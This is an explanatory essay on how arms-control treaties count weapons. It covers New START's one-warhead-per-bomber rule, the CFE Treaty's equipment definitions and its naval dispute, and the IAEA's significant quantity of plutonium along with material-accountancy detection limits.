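Under the New START Treaty, the parties agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead. Inspectors could still check how many nuclear weapons were on a bomber, but what they found did not change the total.

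### The same 99 bombers under each treaty

In September 1990 the Soviet Union's cruise-missile bombers were Bears, which counted as 672 warheads, and Blackjacks, which counted as 120. At eight warheads per bomber, that implies 84 Bears and 15 Blackjacks. The table counts these 99 aircraft again, assuming that all are deployed and none has become a conventional bomber.

| Rule | 84 Bears | 15 Blackjacks | Total |
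|---|---|---|---|
| START I, eight each | 672 | 120 | 792 |
| START II, as equipped | 504 to 1,344 | 180 | 684 to 1,524 |
| Moscow Treaty | No agreed value | No agreed value | No agreed total |
| New START, one each | 84 | 15 | 99 |

The START II total is a range because it depends on how many of the Bears were H6s, counted as six weapons each, and how many were H16s, counted as 16. START I had counted every Bear as eight, which was two too many for an H6 and eight too few for an H16. If at least 11 of the 84 were H16s, START II would have given a higher total than START I. New START gives an eighth of the START I figure for the same aircraft, so nobody can compare bomber totals across the treaties without first recounting them.

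### How much the rule left out

Kristensen applied the New START counting rule to the forces of 2010. He estimated that the United States had 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia 2,600. The rule would have counted about 1,650 for the United States and 1,740 for Russia, leaving out some 450 American and 860 Russian warheads.

The Russian estimate is the weaker of the two. The Congressional Research Service lists 76 Russian bombers for July 2009. If these counted as 76 warheads and the rule left another 860 uncounted, each bomber had about 12. That looks more like a typical load than a stock observed at the bases. If Russia kept its bomber warheads elsewhere, as Semenov describes, the 2002 American definition would also have excluded many of them.

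The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) pointed out that whether the rule undercounts depends on what "deployed" means. If only loaded weapons are deployed, one per bomber is too many. Five years later, Kristensen made this correction himself in *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time*. The official American total was 1,538, but he estimated that about 1,450 warheads were on missiles. The other 88 or so were counted for bombers that carried no weapons.

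This is a fair defence of the treaty's consistency. New START did not count stored missile warheads, so counting stored bomber weapons would have held bombers to a stricter rule.

The claim that New START cut deployed warheads by 30% does not hold, because it compares a limit that included weapons stored at American bomber bases with one that did not. Suppose a country has 1,600 warheads on missiles and 600 weapons for 77 bombers, which is close to what the Congressional Research Service expected the United States to have under the Moscow Treaty. This force counts as 2,200 warheads by the American method but 1,677 under New START, which counts each bomber as one warhead. To reach 1,550, the country has to take 127 warheads off its missiles and can leave all 600 bomber weapons where they are. That shrinks the force by less than 6%, although the limit is 30% lower. The country would also have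 to cut its deployed missiles and bombers to 700, but it could move warheads from the missiles it retired to those it kept.

Ford noted that a country already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only 150 weapons, even before allowing for the bomber rule. With the rule, it might not have to remove any. Suppose its 1,700 warheads included 500 for 60 bombers. New START would count these 1,700 as 1,200 + 60 = 1,260, so the country could add 290 warheads to its missiles and still meet the limit of 1,550.

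The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that the treaty set no actual limit on deployed strategic warheads. That is nearly true on paper. A country that used its full allowance of 700 deployed missiles and bombers on bombers carrying 20 weapons each would count as having 700 warheads but could deliver 14,000. But it would first have to build hundreds of bombers in view of the other side's satellites.

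### Why one?

American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count real bomber weapons and that Russia refused, to keep inspectors out of its storage bunkers. The cables support the main part of this account, though they show that Russia also objected to the cost and questioned whether the checks would work. The refusal explains why the parties assigned each bomber an agreed number of warheads, but not why that number was one. START I had used ten and eight, and START II had relied on inspections of the aircraft alone, so neither required access to a bunker. Kristensen asked at the time why the number was not ten, or 12, which he gave as a mid-range load for the two countries' bombers.

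The number of warheads assigned to each bomber and the overall limit depend on each other. Under New START, which counted each bomber as one warhead, the force of 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers counted as 1,420 warheads. If each bomber counted as ten, the total would be 1,960. To leave the same room for missile warheads, the parties would have had to raise the limit from 1,550 to 2,090, only 5% below the Moscow Treaty's 2,200. The cables Semenov cites contain no evidence that negotiators chose one warhead per bomber for this reason, but a low value did make a low limit easier to accept.

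The US government explained that bomber weapons should be counted at a discount because bombers take much longer than missiles to reach their targets and their commanders can recall them on the way, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise first strike. Counting bomber weapons at a discount encourages countries to rely on them instead of on missiles. This is a sound reason for some discount, and American negotiators had sought one for decades. It is harder to see why the discount should be 95% for a B-52 with 20 weapons when it was only half under START I.

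The argument also depends on a separate limit for missile warheads, which START I had and New START lacked. Under START I, that limit kept a country from using the whole bomber discount to put more warheads on missiles. Under New START's single warhead limit, as Kristensen observed, a country could use every place the bomber rule freed for a warhead on a fast missile, the weapon the discount was supposed to discourage. Russia also did not accept the premise that some strategic weapons are more destabilizing than others. Semenov writes that it had already rejected this distinction in the START II talks.

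The best argument for counting one warhead per bomber is still that the rule was easy to check, although the two sides later disagreed about when a converted bomber stopped counting. Part of that advantage remains now that the treaty has expired. In February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the expired limits as long as the United States did, according to The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if US Does* (2026). Without inspections, neither government can confirm how many warheads are on the other's missiles, but each can still count the other's bombers by satellite.

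## Drawing the boundary: which vehicles and aircraft counted under the CFE Treaty

Negotiators of strategic arms treaties could agree on what a bomber was but argued about how many warheads to count for it. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), each tank counted as one tank, and the 22 countries instead had to agree on which of their vehicles were tanks.

The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited each group to 20,000 battle tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Officials called these five classes treaty-limited equipment. On the day of signature the two groups declared 201,005 items between them, according to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter from an American official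 history.

### The definitions

The treaty first defines a battle tank by its purpose, as a self-propelled armoured vehicle "capable of heavy firepower", mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires straight at its target. It has good protection, can cross rough country, and is "not designed and equipped primarily to transport combat troops". The definition then adds criteria that an inspector can check with a tape measure and a data sheet. The vehicle must run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees.

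Unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, tools, crew and removable reactive armour. Like the standard displacement of 1922, it differs from the weight in combat, but because it excludes fuel, a country could not get a vehicle under the weight threshold by draining its fuel.

The description of purpose takes precedence over the measurements, according to the State Department analysis sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991). The drafters were thinking of future weapons. If a country built a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but more capable gun, the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body of all the parties, could change the 75 mm test to include it. But the group decided by consensus, so the vehicle's owner could block the change. Italy was already developing the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle with a tank's gun, so the drafters wrote the definition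 to include new wheeled vehicles that met all the other tests.

The treaty divided armoured combat vehicles into three kinds. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and as a rule has a weapon of less than 20 mm calibre. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad, but has a cannon of at least 20 mm and normally lets the soldiers fire from inside. A heavy armament combat vehicle weighs at least 6 tonnes, has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and fits none of the other definitions.

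Under the treaty, artillery meant guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm or more that mainly fire indirectly, at targets the crew can't see. The parties left out a Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun because its indirect fire was inaccurate.

Combat aircraft were harder to agree on. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could deliver munitions. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to count by mission and leave out defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. NATO objected that this would give states a legal way to hide aircraft, since an aircraft's mission can change overnight. The final definition follows NATO's approach and covers aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets", as well as any version of such an aircraft used for other work, such as reconnaissance.

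The treaty defined an attack helicopter as one equipped to use guided weapons and fitted with an integrated system for aiming them. An owner could take a multi-purpose helicopter out of the count by removing its guided-weapons capability, but a helicopter designed primarily for guided weapons stayed in the count.

### The lists

Definitions like these leave room for argument over individual vehicles, so the parties settled most cases by naming specific types. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists the types the countries then had, from the American M-1 tank to the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* counts more than 240 types in the five classes.

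Under the protocol's type rule, every model and version of a listed tank counted as a tank, so a country could not take a T-72 out of the count by changing its radio or giving the new version another name. SALT II had treated missile launchers in much the same way.

The parties could not apply the rule so strictly to personnel carriers, because armies use the same hulls for radio vans, mortar carriers and repair vehicles. The treaty called these vehicles "look-alikes". A look-alike has the same chassis as a carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembles it from outside, but has no gun of 20 mm or more and cannot transport an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the ceilings, though countries had to report them. The American M113 hull alone was used for 21 kinds of look-alike.

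A version was exempt from the count only if the protocol named it. For instance, the protocol lists the BTR-40 CP, the command version of the Soviet BTR-40 personnel carrier, as a look-alike. Every other BTR-40 counted, even one with no room for soldiers.

A look-alike and a troop carrier might appear the same in an outside photograph, so the parties also had to exchange interior photographs that showed the difference. The protocol specified black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 cm, with a striped measuring rod in the frame and the vehicle filling at least 80% of the picture's height or width.

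The treaty divided trainer aircraft in a similar way. Primary trainers, built for basic flying instruction with at most limited armament, did not count. The Alpha Jet A was listed as a combat aircraft and the Alpha Jet E as a primary trainer. Two-seat trainer versions of combat aircraft did count, but a country could reclassify a limited number of them within 40 months by disarming them completely.

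When a country brought a new type or version into service, it had to notify the others, and the parties had to start updating the lists within 60 days. An update was not an amendment to the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it.

### Four Soviet vehicles

The table applies the definitions to four vehicles. The weights are approximate and include crew and ammunition, so the unladen weights would be lower.

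| Vehicle | Weight | Main weapon | Transports a squad | Class in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-55 | 36 tonnes | 100 mm gun | No | Battle tank |
| PT-76 | 14 tonnes | 76 mm gun | No | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| BMP-1 | 13 tonnes | 73 mm gun | Yes | Armoured infantry fighting vehicle |
| MT-LB | 12 tonnes | 7.62 mm machine gun | Yes | Armoured personnel carrier, unless modified |

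The T-55 meets every criterion for a tank. The PT-76, a light amphibious vehicle, has tracks, a full turret and a gun just above the minimum calibre, but it is too light to count as a tank. It doesn't transport a squad, so it is neither a personnel carrier nor an infantry fighting vehicle. It counts as a heavy armament combat vehicle because it weighs more than 6 tonnes and has a gun larger than 75 mm. Each group could have only 1,500 of these within its limit of 30,000 armoured combat vehicles.

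The BMP-1 does not meet the treaty's definition of a tank because it was designed to carry an infantry squad. It is also too light, and the calibre of its gun is too small. The protocol lists it as an infantry fighting vehicle, and its 73 mm gun is far above the 20 mm minimum for that category. Some versions without a gun, such as the BMP-1 KSh command vehicle, are look-alikes.

The MT-LB was hard to classify. It has a light machine gun and seats for a squad, which makes it a personnel carrier. But the Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns that the treaty didn't limit, and Soviet negotiators wanted to leave the vehicle out altogether. As a compromise, a footnote to the protocol let a country turn an MT-LB into a look-alike by removing the squad seats on the left-hand side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported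 10,200 MT-LBs and said that only 1,300 were unmodified when it signed. The other 8,900 did not count, though they equaled almost 30% of the ceiling for the Soviet Union's whole group of countries.

This was a generous trade. The change left the seats on the right-hand side in place. The American analysis of the footnote considered this as effective as the changes made to many Western look-alikes, but another State Department commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, says only that it reduced the number of troops the vehicle could carry.

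### Where an item was and who held it

The treaty counted a T-55 only if it was in the area of application, which ran from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and left out south-eastern Turkey. The parties divided this area into zones to keep either group from massing its forces near the dividing line in Germany. Each group could have 7,500 tanks in active units in the innermost zone, which took in Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries. The limit for active units rose to 10,300 and then 11,800 in successively wider zones, and to 16,500 for the whole area. The outer flanks, from Norway to the Caucasus, could therefore hold 16,500 − 11,800 = 4,700 active tanks per group. The zone limits did not apply to aircraft and helicopters, because they could cross a zone in minutes.

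The remaining 3,500 tanks had to stay in designated storage sites but still counted towards the 20,000. Moving a tank from a regiment to a depot therefore lowered the number in active units but not the total, while moving it east of the Urals removed it from both counts.

No single country could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined total, which for tanks meant a limit of 13,300. In practice this limited only the Soviet Union.

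The treaty counted all items in the area, whoever owned them, apart from listed exceptions. These included items still in manufacture, in museums, awaiting export, or crossing the area for no more than seven days. Police and other internal security forces could keep armoured combat vehicles outside the count, but their tanks and artillery counted. There was no exception for equipment held by the navy.

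### Getting an item out of the count

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) required a country over its limit to do more than declare a tank retired, and gave it a choice of methods for destroying the tank. The country could cut the tank up by severing the gun close to the breech, cutting pieces from the turret opening, and removing the parts of the hull that held the final drive. It could also blow the tank up, squeeze the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower, or drop a wrecking ball on it until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. It could convert combat aircraft into target drones.

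Conversion to civilian use was cheaper, so the parties restricted it. They listed the vehicles that could be converted, including the T-55, and the permitted uses, such as bulldozers, cranes and fire engines. A country could convert either 5.7% of its tank allowance, up to a maximum of 750 tanks, or 150 tanks, whichever was greater. The Soviet Union's allowance was 13,150 tanks, and 5.7% of that is 749.6, so the percentage and the cap gave it almost the same number.

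### The equipment behind the Urals

The treaty based each country's obligation to destroy equipment on what it had in the treaty area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater. Equipment moved out before signature therefore did not add to the obligation. By its own figures, the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 and 20,694 on the eve of signature. Its allowance was 13,150, so it would have had to destroy 28,430 tanks based on the 1988 figure, but only 7,544 based on the later one.

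Much of the difference was equipment that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) put the total withdrawn there since January 1989 at 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery. Of these 57,300 items, 20,800 had gone to units in the east, and most of the rest were in storage.

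The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) recorded that administration officials had predicted the destruction of some 100,000 pieces of Soviet equipment, but the committee now expected about 23,000. It gave several reasons for the withdrawals, including Soviet cuts announced before the treaty and agreements to leave Eastern Europe, but it also thought the Soviet military wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. The British minister Douglas Hogg told the House of Commons that the stockpiling was worrying but "not illegal under the treaty" (Hansard (1991)).

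In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals by the end of 1995. That was 14,500 items, a quarter of what it had moved there. It also promised not to store the equipment in complete sets for military formations, which would have allowed a quick return. These promises were political and gave other countries no right of inspection, so those countries would have to check compliance by satellite.

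The baseline also caused a dispute over how much Soviet equipment had left the area before the treaty was signed. Additional views printed with the report of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1991) alleged that 18,000 undeclared Soviet items were still there on the day of signature, and claimed conclusive evidence for about 4,000. By January 1991, however, American intelligence had reportedly estimated the discrepancy at 2,000 to 3,000. Inspections did not begin until July 1992, too late to count what had been in the area at signature. The committee told the American government to keep seeking clarification, and to seek further reductions if the president found that a country had declared too few items.

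### Tanks in the navy

The other dispute nearly ended the treaty. The data the Soviet Union handed over at the signing left out more than 6,000 items in the area because they belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence and other organisations. It had also moved three motorised rifle divisions from the army to naval command. The Soviet Union held that the treaty did not cover naval forces, so their equipment did not count.

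The Soviet reading had some precedent. To get an agreement on combat aircraft, the parties had accepted a separate political declaration that let the Soviet Union keep 400 land-based naval aircraft outside the ceiling. But they had written no such exception for ground equipment, and the other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading. In Moscow in December 1990, the American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that the United States would accept that reading "over my dead body". The Soviet Union conceded some items in February 1991 but still left out almost 5,500. The American secretary of state, James Baker, announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate.

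General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, brought a compromise to Washington in May. It led to the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), presented at a conference of all 22 signatories in Vienna on 14 June. Coastal defence and naval infantry could keep up to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. In return, the Soviet Union would cut the equipment of its other forces by the same numbers, so that its total, navy included, stayed within its limits, and the tank total remained 13,150.

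The exception for internal security allowed the Rocket Forces to have 1,701 personnel carriers that did not count. Apart from stated exceptions, all land-based equipment in the five classes would count "irrespective of assignment", so any future transfer would not remove equipment from the count.

The statement was legally binding but formally separate from the treaty, and it left open which side had been right. The drafters referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying that the treaty limited the naval equipment. Each side could therefore keep its interpretation while accepting the same number.

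Half of the 933 extra tanks, or 466.5, had to be destroyed inside the area. Soviet negotiators called it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467. The parties allowed 753 of the 1,725 armoured combat vehicles to be converted by the MT-LB method, which replaced seats with ammunition racks.

### What the treaty removed

The treaty entered into force in July 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and its successors had divided the Soviet allowance. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, reported that by the November 1995 deadline the parties, now 30, had disposed of 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured combat vehicles, 9,349 pieces of artillery, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. These 47,424 items were 95% of what the treaty required. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, puts the total after 20 years at more than 72,000.

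Some weapons left the count without being destroyed. Germany, which had inherited the East German army's equipment, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Other countries used the exception for items awaiting export. Belarus stopped destroying equipment for most of 1995 because of the cost. By the end of that year, Russia had met only about a third of the pledge on equipment east of the Urals. The other parties later agreed that Russia could, under certain conditions, leave vehicles in the open with their hoods up until they decayed.

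The parties carried out 2,351 inspections in the same period. A team named the site it would inspect only after landing in the country. Inspectors could not demand to enter a building whose doors were less than two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through. *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* describes arguments about access, including Russian and Czech claims that a declared site ended at the fence around the military unit. A team could also request a challenge inspection of an area outside the declared sites, though the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that no equipment limited by the treaty was there. The naval compromise relied on challenge inspections, and in April 1994 an American team carried one out in an area at Arkhangelsk where coastal defence forces were stationed. Wallner found that most of the declared information stood up to inspection.

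### How the treaty ended

The first serious breach of the treaty was of a zone limit. Russia's flank zone covered more than half of its European territory, but Russia could have only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units there. The limit was set when Soviet generals worried about Germany. Russia exceeded it when it went to war in Chechnya, which was inside the zone.

Russia also tried to lower the totals it reported. In 1995 it declared that several hundred items, most of them in the flank zone, were awaiting removal from the area, an exception the treaty doesn't contain. It left naval infantry out of its flank total, four years after promising to count it. The parties called the breach technical and in 1996 made the zone smaller. From 1999 Russia could have up to 3,700 armoured combat vehicles in the smaller zone.

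A wider revision in 1999 replaced the two groups with national limits, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty on 12 December 2007, and the UK Ministry of Defence (2014) noted that Russia had supplied no data since. According to the Hudson Institute, Russian officials complained about NATO's enlargement and about restrictions on troops inside Russia. Russia completed its withdrawal in November 2023. doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, shows that all 16 original NATO parties then suspended the treaty, eight in 2023 and eight in 2024.

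Almost all the serious disputes were about where a vehicle was, which service owned it, or when it had left, rather than whether it met the physical definition of a tank. Vague drafting did not cause the naval dispute either, since 21 of 22 governments read the text the same way and the other had an obvious reason not to.

The boundary also depended on geography and membership, which the drafters had made much harder to change than the list of vehicles. By 2004 all the treaty's eastern parties outside the former Soviet Union had joined NATO, but the original treaty still counted Polish tanks in the same group as Russian ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejects the Russian argument that enlargement could put NATO over its limits, because the limits applied to the treaty's western group, which never included the new members. The Center is right about the law, but because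 the groups stayed fixed, the count no longer measured the balance between the two sides that might fight each other.

Simonet, a former adviser to the French delegation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, suggests that the treaty's definitions and inspection procedures could one day be a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine. The tank and artillery definitions would need little change, but the aircraft definition would need more because it doesn't mention a pilot or a minimum size. Read literally, it counts a small fixed-wing drone built to carry a bomb as a combat aircraft, the same as a MiG-29. Negotiators would have to add a minimum weight, as the treaty has for tanks, or a minimum range, and decide whether to count smaller drones at all.

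## Setting a quantity worth detecting: the IAEA's significant quantity

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, the amount whose disappearance inspectors aim to detect. It does not limit how much a state may own, whereas a country that exceeded its CFE limit on tanks had to destroy the surplus. A state without nuclear weapons can lawfully own tonnes of plutonium for its power reactors if it declares the material and lets the IAEA check it. Like some thresholds for AI training, the significant quantity triggers scrutiny but does not prohibit anything. The state's safeguards agreement separately prohibits diversion, the removal of nuclear material for weapons or for unknown purposes, and diverting 1 kg violates the agreement just as diverting 8 kg does.

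### The values and where they came from

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and all uranium bombs built so far. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically to about 4% for power reactors. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched at 20% or more and low enriched below that. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

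The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. Because only the uranium-235 counts, one significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, 125 kg enriched to 20%, or 1,875 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4%.

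A significant quantity is larger than a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions, because it allows for the material a state would lose in conversion and machining. It is also more than a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb reportedly used 6.1 kg of plutonium, according to Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, and in 1951 the United States tested devices with only 1 to 2 kg. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, nevertheless describe the significant quantity as the estimated minimum for a weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects that reading.

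The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the IAEA to detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" in time, but gives no figures. The IAEA asked a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to supply them. In 1977 the group recommended values for the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. It presented them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

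The amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium go back further, to a 1967 United Nations document. They are based on a state making its first bomb without the techniques that let experienced weapon states use less material. The IAEA has printed the values in its glossary since 1980, and stated in the 2001 edition that the glossary "has no legal status" (IAEA, 2001).

### How the figure sets the inspectors' work

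The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity, either over a whole accounting period (usually a year) or abruptly between inspectors' visits.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could use diverted material. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, the time needed to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and assembled the rest of the weapon. The IAEA then sets a timeliness goal, the longest it aims to take to detect an abrupt diversion.

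| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
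| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals can be longer in states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

Cochran found the goals in the first two rows puzzling, since they are longer than the conversion times. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. He considered the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days realistic, because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. But he thought even a ten-day goal would leave too little time for diplomacy to stop the state. He also noted that the IAEA's budget and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

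The significant quantity also determines how many items the inspectors measure at each visit. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least four of them. The IAEA calculates the number to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number a diverter would have to empty, and β is the chance the inspectors accept of missing the diversion. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, β is 0.1 and n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 43.8, so they check 44. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the diverter would need only two containers and the inspectors would have to check 69. At 1 kg they would have to check 90.

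This calculation assumes the diverter empties whole containers. The diverter could instead take a little from each, so the inspectors weigh and analyse some containers more precisely.

### Material unaccounted for

Counting containers works in a store or at a reactor, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and some of it sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste. The operator therefore keeps accounts, and at the end of each period cleans out the plant and measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

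MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,900 kg. Its records then show 600 kg. If the operator measures 580 kg, the MUF is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

A shortfall of that size is not evidence of theft, because every figure in the sum is measured with some error. The IAEA's standard for plutonium reprocessing, set in the 1970s, is an overall uncertainty of 1%, which gives a standard deviation of 80 kg for 8,000 kg of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, contained in 800 tonnes of spent fuel that is roughly 1% plutonium.

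The inspectors have to decide how big a shortfall should raise an alarm. The advisory group recommended a false-alarm rate of no more than 5% and a detection probability of 90–95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. But a diverter who took exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent shortfall as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the amount taken must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is about 3.3 standard deviations, which at this plant is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

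*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives a similar figure for Rokkasho. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that the smallest loss the IAEA could reliably detect there from annual accounts would be 246 kg.

The accounts are almost useless for detecting a diversion of one significant quantity. Taking 8 kg increases the expected shortfall by a tenth of a standard deviation, so the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. To detect 8 kg with 95% confidence, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1% to 0.03%. The IAEA's strictest standard for any kind of plant is 0.2%, for uranium enrichment.

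The IAEA acknowledged the problem and for a time judged large plants by a looser "accountancy verification goal", based on what their instruments could detect, but it had dropped this goal by 1991. Some described this as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suggested that it could also conceal how poor the accounting was. He is right that, statistically, dropping the looser goal did not make the strict one any more achievable.

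### Seals, cameras and more frequent accounts

One response is to close the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. With monthly accounts, the example plant would handle 667 kg per period, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. With weekly accounts, that figure would be about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. These calculations leave out the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment, and that error can be large.

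A full clean-out and measurement of a big plant takes about a week, according to Kuperman and colleagues, so operators can't do one every week. Instead, they use radiation detectors outside the equipment to estimate its contents while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

Weekly accounts are best at catching someone who takes 8 kg at once. Someone who took 150 grams a week would have about 8 kg in a year. Inspectors could look for this by adding up the weekly results, but their chance of detecting it depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation for the year would be about 11 kg, instead of the 80 kg it would be if they didn't cancel. A miscalibrated instrument makes the same error every week, so its errors don't cancel.

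The IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. If a seal on a tank is intact, inspectors have good reason to think nobody has opened the tank since their last visit. Cameras over a spent-fuel pool can show whether someone has moved fuel to the cutting machines without declaring it. These measures make inspectors less dependent on the plant's accounts, because a diverter has to get material past them as well as hide the loss within the measurement error. Kuperman and colleagues consider them a useful addition but no substitute for better accounting, since a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all.

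At a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator said the plutonium was still in the equipment. Its instrument for measuring the residue in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The operator eventually shut the plant, cleaned out the old equipment and installed new equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

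At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution, almost 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed cell. Nobody noticed the growing discrepancy in the accounts for eight months. The plant's operator had told a 2001 IAEA symposium that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The first warning did come from the safeguards department, at a time when several safety instruments were not working. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but a diversion of the same size could have gone unnoticed for as long.

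### Is 8 kg too much?

Cochran and Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the IAEA's values "technically indefensible" and proposed cutting them to about an eighth, or 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They estimated that for an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, about the size of the Nagasaki explosion, a designer with 1945 technology needs about 6 kg of plutonium and a highly skilled designer needs about 3 kg. For 1,000 tons, their estimates were 3 kg and 1 kg.

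The IAEA's 8 kg is therefore reasonable for a state that wants a first bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki and loses some material while making it. It is too high if the explosion can be smaller, even without a more advanced design. Neither the definition nor the table of values specifies an explosive yield, so the two sides can agree about the physics and still disagree about the number. Cochran and Paine estimated that a 1,000-ton explosion in a city would severely damage about 40 blocks, and they thought this was clearly enough to count.

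They also argued that the figure should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state could collect material from several plants. With a significant quantity of 8 kg, a state could take 4 kg from each of two plants without taking the amount inspectors aim to detect from either.

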